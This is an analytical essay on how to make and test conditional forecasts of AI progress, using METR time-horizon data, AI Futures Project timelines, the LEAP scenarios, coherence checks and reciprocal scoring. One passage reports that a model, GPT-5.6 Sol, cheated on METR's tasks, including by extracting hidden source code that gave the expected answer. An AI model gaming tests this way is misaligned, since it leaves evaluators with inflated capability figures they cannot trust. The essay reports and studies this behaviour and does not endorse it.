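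In the simplest of their August models, Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that automated coding corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. He expected the excess over normal speed to double every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. That date assumes unimpeded progress. If companies stopped training new models for half of 2027, and engineers gained nothing from better use of the old ones, the same estimates would give a date of November 2028.

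By November, the group had much shorter timelines. Lifland and colleagues thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". On the same assumption, they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They also argued that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. If the industry takes that advice, the condition will fail and nobody will be able to check the forecasts.

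An overall forecast also requires the chance of a serious slowdown and the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if one occurs. Suppose "probably" means 60 percent without a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut that to 10 percent. If a slowdown has a 25 percent chance, the overall forecast is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 percent. With these estimates, any chance of a slowdown above 20 percent brings the forecast below 50 percent.

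In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. They probably do disagree about the technology, because he also says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028 with no attempt to slow down. The 2027 figure alone doesn't establish this, since he may have lowered it to allow for a slowdown.

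In August, Lifland and colleagues gave no version of their forecasts that allowed for slowdowns, because they thought forecasting what is technically feasible would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to intervene, since it needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. But a reader who wants to know when to expect the technology needs a forecast that includes the likelihood of slowdowns. The group can already use its revised model to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, but it would also need to estimate how likely those policies are.

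A slowdown was a realistic possibility in 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and that AI executives had jointly called for slower research. It's unclear whether a cancelled release would count as a substantial slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher could work inside the company that built it, so the cancellation might not delay that milestone. It could delay AGI as FRI's panel defines it, because that definition requires the system to be on sale. A question writer could remove the ambiguity by setting a threshold, such as a leading company stopping its largest training runs for three months.

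An observer who sees no deliberate slowdown also can't simply adopt the published forecast. Companies and governments are more likely to hold back when progress is alarming, so a year without a slowdown would be some evidence of slower progress (an example of selection on the condition).

### A condition inside the model

The November forecasts rely heavily on one piece of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

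They then ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched this factor. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the two factors together implied slower growth than was typical of the first set. A simpler extrapolation that ignored further acceleration gave July or September 2027.

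The February 2027 date therefore holds only if the factor is right and there is no slowdown. Even in the group's most aggressive version of the model, the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4 percent. If a true factor that high made METR's report ten times as likely, the model's 4 percent should rise to about 29 percent, and slower futures would still be more likely. The report would have to be 24 times as likely to bring the chance to 50 percent.

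METR's report is hard to weigh that precisely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Lifland and colleagues suspect their model was wrong, in which case 4 percent was too low to begin with. They also used several other methods, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The case for 2027 is stronger than it looks from the filtered model alone, but February is a poor summary of it.

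### The METR staff poll

In late 2025, a METR employee, Nikola, informally polled colleagues on how long METR's 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. On average, twelve people gave a 68 percent chance that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave a 29 percent chance that it would exceed 32 hours. These forecasts were conditional on METR reporting a measure comparable to its existing one. Respondents gave only around a 60 percent chance that the question would resolve, because METR didn't have enough tasks longer than eight hours.

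That reason makes the condition a problem. The longer the tasks that AI could complete, the less likely METR was to have a figure it trusted. Suppose a horizon above 32 hours has a 50 percent chance, and METR would report it 30 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a shorter horizon. Out of 100 futures:

| Horizon at end of 2026 | Futures | METR reports a comparable figure | METR does not |
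|---|---|---|---|
| Above 32 hours | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 32 hours or less | 50 | 45 | 5 |

METR reports a figure in 60 futures, the same share as in the poll, and the horizon is above 32 hours in 15 of them, so the correct conditional answer is 25 percent. That is half the true chance of a horizon that long. A reader who drops the condition will think long horizons are unlikely, when in many futures the horizon is long but unmeasured.

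Multiplying the poll's 29 percent by 60 percent gives a 17 percent chance that METR reports a long horizon. The overall chance of a long horizon could be anything from 17 to 57 percent, depending on what happens in the 40 percent of futures without a METR report. For 16 hours, the range is 41 to 81 percent. If long horizons were as common in futures without a report as they are in the illustration, the poll's 29 percent would correspond to an overall chance of about 52 percent.

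Some readers at the time thought even the conditional answers were bold. One pointed out that the poll implied a median above 20 hours, when the latest result was 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. From that result, doubling every seven months would have led to about 10 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months would have led to about 27 hours. In early 2026, another forecaster gave a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Those figures imply roughly a one in three chance of exceeding 32 hours, which is close to the poll's answer.

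### What METR has published since

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that time horizon estimates became more sensitive to analysis choices as AI completed more of the available tasks, a difficulty METR's staff had foreseen. Fixing one mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models' horizons less.

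In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its public tracker, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. By August, the tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no estimate. METR has limited staff and skips some models, so a missing estimate doesn't show that a model's horizon was too long to measure.

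Cheating made another figure, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hard to report. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

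METR then published new results on 20 November, including the horizon of about a working week that Faisal reported second-hand. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon has passed 32 hours, which METR's staff had given a 29 percent chance of happening.

It isn't certain that the condition held, though. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Someone could fairly call this the same measure with a better set of tasks, which METR's staff had been trying to build when they took the poll, but a stricter reader could call it a new measure and annul the question. A similar Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, may resolve N/A if METR changes its tests so much that the results are hard to compare with its 2025 figures.

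Forty hours is also only a third of a doubling above 32, and a correction as large as METR's in March could bring it down to exactly 32. Still, the second-hand figure is the best available evidence, and METR did keep publishing a time horizon, so the long-horizon answer was probably right. One result can't show that 29 percent was too low, but it does show that it was risky in 2025 to treat that percentage as a reason to expect short horizons.

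### Scenarios as conditions

A condition can also be a description of the world, with many details that have to hold together. LEAP has used three such scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. An economist can forecast growth or employment in each one without having to decide how fast AI will improve. For an overall forecast, she has to give each scenario a probability as well. With illustrative numbers:

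| AI progress by 2030 | Chance | Annual economic growth | Share of adults in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 2% | 60% |
| Moderate | 35% | 3% | 58% |
| Rapid | 15% | 6% | 50% |
| Overall | | 2.95% | 57.8% |

Readers are most likely to quote the rapid row, but this economist's overall forecast is growth of about 3 percent. A colleague who accepted all her conditional forecasts but gave the scenarios chances of 20, 40 and 40 percent would forecast overall growth of 4 percent. They would disagree only about how likely each AI scenario is, not about its economic effects, but a survey that collected only overall growth forecasts couldn't reveal that.

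The scenarios also have to cover every possibility. LEAP's slow scenario describes very capable AI, and some readers thought it came close to AGI. A respondent who expects less than that has to pick the slow scenario as the nearest match, even though her growth forecast for it may be higher than for the world she expects.

LEAP's first survey made the probabilities harder to recover, because it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* thanks FRI for revising its report after a dispute over this framing. The share of votes a panelist predicts for a scenario can differ a good deal from the probability she gives it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 5 percent to choose it if it doesn't, so the average share she expects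 is 27.5 percent. But if she answers with the most likely share, she will say 5 percent, and an economist who used that as the scenario's probability would give rapid progress very little weight in the growth forecast.

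## Testing conditional forecasts when few of them resolve

A panelist's forecast of growth under rapid AI progress is useful only if she can judge what would follow from that condition, and nobody knows how well people do this. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own forecasters, noting that most research on accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for conditional forecasts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that experts similarly struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for Bayesian networks, the family of models that includes conditional trees.

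A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The direct test is to collect many of her forecasts, wait for them to resolve, and count how often the events happened.

### How many pairs a test needs

If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance on each of n independent questions and those probabilities are correct, the share that come true will have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). Reducing it to 5 percentage points takes 100 questions.

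Each conditional pair yields at most one scored forecast, because the platform annuls the other branch, and that forecast can't be scored until the milestone question resolves. If each indicator has a 10 percent chance, 1,000 pairs will yield about 900 scored "if no" forecasts and only 100 scored "if yes" forecasts, which are the ones people usually care about. Getting about 100 scored "if yes" forecasts would take 250 pairs with indicators as likely as the six-month coding tasks (40 percent), and 2,000 with indicators as unlikely as the AI-written operating system (5 percent).

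A standard error of 5 points is also fairly lenient. Suppose events that a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen 60 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 170 scored forecasts, or 1,700 pairs with 10 percent indicators. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two percentages to explain why tests of forecasting need so many questions.

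These figures assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI progress are not. In the earlier example of fast and slow worlds, the correct forecast for the milestone was 58 percent if the indicator occurred. Now imagine 100 pairs with those same probabilities, all depending on the same unknown pace of AI progress:

| Pace of progress | Indicators that occur | Milestones reached in those cases | Share |
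|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Slow | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A forecaster who correctly says 58 percent every time will look 12 points too low if progress is fast and 48 points too high if it is slow, so neither result would show that she was right. Because the outcomes of the 100 pairs all depend on the pace of progress, the pairs are closer to one question than to 100 independent ones.

If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 scored forecasts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more questions cannot raise that number above ten. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the number would stay below 100 however many questions were added, so the 5-point standard error could not be reached.

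Using unrelated subjects avoids this, which is one reason Bosse and colleagues want a diverse set of questions. They wrote 1,499 questions on subjects from court cases to hurricanes, but AI isn't among the twelve topics they identify. A forecaster who did well on conditional questions about hurricanes and court cases would have shown a general skill, but we would still be assuming that it extends to AI.

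Rare conditions discourage effort on platforms that score forecasts, much as they do on Manifold. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the right answer is 70 percent and an hour of research moves a forecaster from 60 to 70, her expected score improves by 0.01, but only if the platform scores that branch. If the indicator has a 10 percent chance of happening, the expected improvement falls to 0.001 on the "if yes" branch, compared with 0.009 for an equally improved forecast on the "if no" branch. A forecaster who wants a good score will spend the hour on "if no" or on another question.

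### Coherence checks

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another without waiting for questions to resolve. Many answers in the trees study failed this check at first, and the researchers asked for revisions.

Passing a coherence check after a prompt to revise doesn't show that the new numbers are better. A forecaster might give the indicator a 40 percent chance, automated coding a 70 percent chance if the indicator occurs, and automated coding only a 20 percent chance overall. She can raise the overall chance of automated coding to 28 percent or more, lower the conditional chance to 50 percent, or lower the indicator's chance to 28 percent. Each change satisfies the conjunction rule, but they imply quite different views about AI.

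Failing a consistency check shows that a model's forecasts could be improved, even before any of them resolve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a check on three forecasts: the probability of a first event, of a second event given the first, and of both. If a model gives 40, 70 and 20 percent, it fails, because the first two imply 28 percent for the third. Formulas in the paper's appendix adjust these to a coherent set of about 36.5, 65.2 and 23.8 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, where each forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the new set scores 0.009 higher in total. The gain is the same whether both events happen, only the first does, or the first doesn't and the conditional forecast isn't scored.

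An incoherent set of forecasts can therefore always be improved without any knowledge of the world, but even a coherent set can be badly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

Andrews and Sarkar measured the coherence of fifteen language models' forecasts. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, asking each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit per unit staked that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. On this scale, a forecaster who gives 28 percent to "six-month tasks and then automated coding" but 20 percent to automated coding overall would lose 0.04. The models' average losses ranged from 0.002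 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that coherence could stand in for accuracy when outcomes are years away. Coherence is also much easier to measure. Of 105 comparisons between two models, 101 showed a clear difference in coherence, but only 32 showed one in accuracy.

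There are two reasons not to rely too much on the correlation between coherence and accuracy. First, some of the models had training data from after the dates they were forecasting. A model that had memorized the returns would be both coherent and accurate, so memory alone could produce part of the correlation. Second, more capable models are probably better at both arithmetic and forecasting. If so, making a forecaster more coherent wouldn't necessarily make her more accurate. A prompt to revise might correct her arithmetic without changing her judgment about AI.

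Irrelevant context in the prompt could also increase a model's incoherence tenfold, and even a news headline about the company increased it substantially. Models were less coherent when they had to answer questions linking two stocks as well as questions about each one. Conditional forecasts link two events, so a model may do worse on a tree than its coherence on simple questions suggests.

### Judging the parts and adding them up

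Psychologists have tested whether people do better when they split a judgment into conditional parts. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. The students gave a probability directly for some answers, and for others they used a related event to give a series of conditional probabilities, which the researchers combined. The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when students repeated the questionnaire.

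Part of the benefit comes from errors cancelling out. Say the forecaster's three numbers for automated coding (0.40, 0.70 and 0.30) each have an independent random error of about 10 points. The total includes 40 percent of the error in the 0.70 conditional forecast and 60 percent of the error in the 0.30 one. It also includes 40 percent of the error in the 0.40, because the two conditional forecasts are 40 points apart. The total then has an error of about 8 points, compared with 10 for a direct guess of the same quality. The 1996 study found that combining the parts also made overly extreme answers less common.

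This supports Hickman and Agrawal's view that a total calculated from conditional forecasts deserves more trust than a first guess. But the experiments scored only the total, so a student could overestimate one conditional probability, underestimate the other, and still score well. Someone who wants to know what six-month tasks would mean for automated coding needs each conditional probability to be right, because only one of them applies once the indicator resolves. General-knowledge questions also have answers that already exist, so answering them doesn't require imagining a future in which a condition holds.

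Language models also seem to benefit from splitting questions. When Bosse and colleagues had a forecasting system break questions into subquestions, its average Brier score improved to 0.132, from 0.141 for its ordinary forecasts on the same questions. These were real forecasts that later resolved, but the subquestions also led the system to do more research, which might explain the improvement. The scores were again for the final forecasts only.

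### Conditional trees for baseball

Conditional forecasts would be much easier to test on a subject where both the indicator and the milestone resolve within hours. McCaslin and colleagues mention an FRI experiment with conditional trees about the outcomes of baseball games, and suggest comparing it with the AI study. A search turned up no results from the experiment.

Baseball would suit such a test well. A Major League regular season has 2,430 games, so if forecasts were conditioned on an early event with a 10 percent chance in each game, about 240 "if yes" forecasts could be scored in a year. Most games are mostly unrelated to one another, which largely solves the problem of correlation. Researchers could also test whether the indicators people consider informative actually help predict the outcome.

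The last test would compare forecasts from before and after an indicator resolves. In the example about automated coding, the forecaster's 46 percent forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.248. If her conditional forecasts are right, learning whether AI can do six-month tasks should lower the expected score to 0.210. A baseball tree with the same probabilities would have the same expected scores, and a season of games could show whether the improvement is that large. If her conditional forecasts were too far apart, the improvement would be smaller, and her scores might get worse.

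A good result would be only modestly encouraging about AI forecasts, because baseball forecasters have more than a century of records to draw on. They can look up how often a team that trails by three runs after five innings goes on to win, but no such records exist for companies whose AI can do six months of software work. A bad result would be more informative, because people who can't make good conditional forecasts with those records are unlikely to do better without them.

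McCaslin and colleagues also want someone to repeat the conditional trees process on other policy questions that resolve soon. This would be more like forecasting AI than baseball is, since forecasters would have fewer records to consult, but it would be slower and supply far fewer cases.

### Paying people to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts that may never resolve. The organizers divide forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. They ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions.

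Reciprocal questions can provide scores for both branches of a conditional pair within days, including the branch that a platform would later annul. Forecasters can therefore be scored even if the indicator is rare, and without waiting until 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question in a tournament, so that forecasters get some feedback while they wait. It calls this a "silver-standard" measure, to be trusted only to the extent that it reduces noise and bias or helps predict real outcomes.

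Karger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why people would answer honestly. Each forecaster does some research and arrives at an estimate, which is the truth plus a random error. She wants her answer to be close to the truth, because she cares about accuracy, and close to the others' average, because of the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say. If everyone's errors are random and centred on zero, she expects the others' average to equal her own estimate, so she should report that estimate.

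The argument fails if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose both teams have read the same few reports and give automated coding a 70 percent chance if AI can do six-month tasks, when the right figure is 40 percent. Everyone on both teams will get an excellent score. A member who works out the right figure will expect to lose money by reporting it, unless she thinks the other team will work it out too.

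The method also has to stop people from agreeing on a lazy answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one gains by answering differently from the others. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one of them always works hard and they all believe that careful work leads to the same answer.

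That second assumption looks doubtful for AI risk. After weeks of careful work in FRI's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.12 percent and the concerned participants' was 20 percent. A reciprocal tournament within either group would reward answers near that group's median, so the organizers would largely determine the result by choosing whom to invite. Mixing the groups wouldn't fix this, because the median would depend on how many people came from each.

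Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who finds an untranslated article may leave it out of her answer because she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they learn. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. This works for public information that is hard to find, but an AI company employee who knows about an unreleased model can't assume that anyone on the other team knows about it, or would be free to share it if they did. In a reciprocal tournament about AI timelines, the best-informed people would therefore have a reason to leave what they know privately out of their forecasts.

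Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the last day of that month. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives the median error on a standardized scale.

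| Group | Error of the median forecast | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against real outcomes on the main measure, shown in the middle column (p = .40). It did slightly worse on the other measure (p = .03) and clearly beat the lottery on both. People also spent about as much time on the survey under reciprocal scoring as they did when offered prizes for accuracy.

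All ten questions were unconditional and resolved in less than four weeks. People can find recent figures for oil prices and COVID-19 cases, and the superforecasters whom participants had to match were good at this kind of question, so shared error was probably small. The experiment shows that the incentive works when skilled forecasters are close to the truth. A test of AI forecasts would need to establish whether they are close to the truth about AI in 2040.

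A second study did use conditional questions. Two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then predicted them again for each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies, assuming the government adopted them immediately. Specifying an immediate policy change avoids selection on the condition, because forecasters don't have to consider what would lead a government to act. According to Karger and colleagues, the teams converged on recommendations that hold up well in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence because the prizes rewarded it. The comparison with later research on the policies matters more, although that research also relies on estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

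### Language models as forecasters

Language models could answer thousands of conditional questions in an afternoon, including those that will probably lapse, which can bore human forecasters. They can also answer the "if yes" and "if no" halves of a pair in separate sessions, without access to the first answer, while a person who answers one right after the other will remember it.

FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, already has such a product, described in *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*. A user supplies a condition, and a model forecasts the outcome with and without it, as a probability, a quantity or a range of dates. A separate tool handles conditions the user can control, because the effect of choosing a condition is a causal question. The company gives no accuracy figures for the conditional forecasts.

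FutureSearch says that forecasting both branches together keeps them coherent, but any two probabilities for the branches are coherent with each other. They can conflict only with a third number, such as the unconditional forecast. To check coherence, a user therefore also has to ask for the unconditional forecast and the indicator's probability, preferably in separate sessions.

Automated question writing could supply many of the questions needed for testing. Bosse and colleagues' system starts from news articles and company forecasts, searches the web and proposes questions. Other AI agents then reject any that are ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. The system wrote 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025 and kept 1,499, all due to resolve by the end of the year. An expert checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that 3 needed annulment. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment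 rate of about 4 percent, half the historical rate on Metaculus. The expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve each question, so resolving 1,000 pairs by hand would take weeks.

Most of these questions are unrelated, so they can't simply be joined into conditional pairs. A system for writing pairs would have to find an early event that bears on each later one. Mistakes in resolving the questions would also matter more. Bosse and colleagues estimate that their automated resolver is wrong about 5 percent of the time, counting questions that it should have annulled. Suppose it wrongly resolves only 1 percent of "no" answers as "yes". Of 1,000 indicators that each have a 10 percent chance of happening, about 100 would happen, and the resolver would wrongly count about nine more. About one in twelve of the scored "if yes" forecasts would then depend on an indicator that never happened.

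Models might also write the indicators. In a 2023 trial at Manifest, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 outdid the human writers. The judges didn't know which indicators the model had written, so they weren't simply favouring it. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives no scores or number of participants, though. A confusing question could also have scored well by leading judges to contradict themselves, because the measure counts inconsistency as information. Even a perfectly consistent judge can only report how much an indicator would change her mind. Comparing Brier scores before and after the indicator resolves would show whether the change made her forecasts more accurate.

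### When the model may know the answer

Researchers can test models on past events without waiting, but a model may have read about the outcome during training. Andrews and Sarkar guarded against this by choosing stock returns from after the release of their main model, GPT-OSS-120B, though they could not do this for every other model they compared. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) takes 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on the prediction site Polymarket and compares models' scores on events before and after the end of their training data. If a model does much better on the earlier events, memory is a likely explanation.

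A model's memory of past events can also show up in its answers to conditional questions. A model that has memorized that a milestone was reached may give it a high probability whether or not the question assumes that the indicator occurred. The gap between the two forecasts then shrinks towards zero. FutureSearch's page treats two nearly identical branches as a sign that the condition doesn't affect the forecast outcome, which is reasonable for future events. For past events, the similarity could equally mean that the model has memorized the outcome.

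A model's memory also makes the annulled branch look more testable than it is. A researcher can ask a model what would have happened if an indicator hadn't occurred in 2023, and the model may give a fluent answer based on later commentary. But no one can check whether the answer is right, because that branch never happened.

A cleaner test would use pairs in which both events fall after the model's training data end. The researcher would ask for the two conditional forecasts, wait for the indicator to resolve, tell the model the result and ask for a new forecast of the milestone. Comparing the new forecast with the matching conditional one would show whether the model updates as its conditional forecast implied. Once the milestone resolved, the researcher could score both forecasts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) addresses the updating part of this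 test.

This method can test forecasts only over short periods. If a model's training data end in January, by December such pairs can span at most eleven months. Bosse and colleagues partly avoid starting again with each new model by saving the web research for a question and giving it, with its date, to later models. That works only while the later models' training data still end before the outcomes. A researcher can therefore have thousands of conditional forecasts from a current model and still be unable to test how well it forecasts five years ahead.

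### Accuracy or consistency

These methods compare a conditional forecast with different things, and only some of those are outcomes:

| Method | What it compares | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence check | A forecaster's probabilities with one another | Consistency |
| Splitting a judgment into parts | The combined forecast with the outcome | Accuracy of the total, not of each conditional forecast |
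| Reciprocal scoring | One forecaster with other skilled forecasters | Agreement |
| Short-range pairs, such as baseball | The scored branch with the outcome | Accuracy on that subject |
| Models tested on events after their training | The scored branch with the outcome | The model's accuracy over months |

Researchers can already apply coherence checks and reciprocal scoring to conditional forecasts about AI in 2040, but neither measures their accuracy. The last two methods in the table measure accuracy, but only on questions that resolve soon. A forecaster could pass every test and still be wrong about what six-month coding tasks would mean for automated coding.
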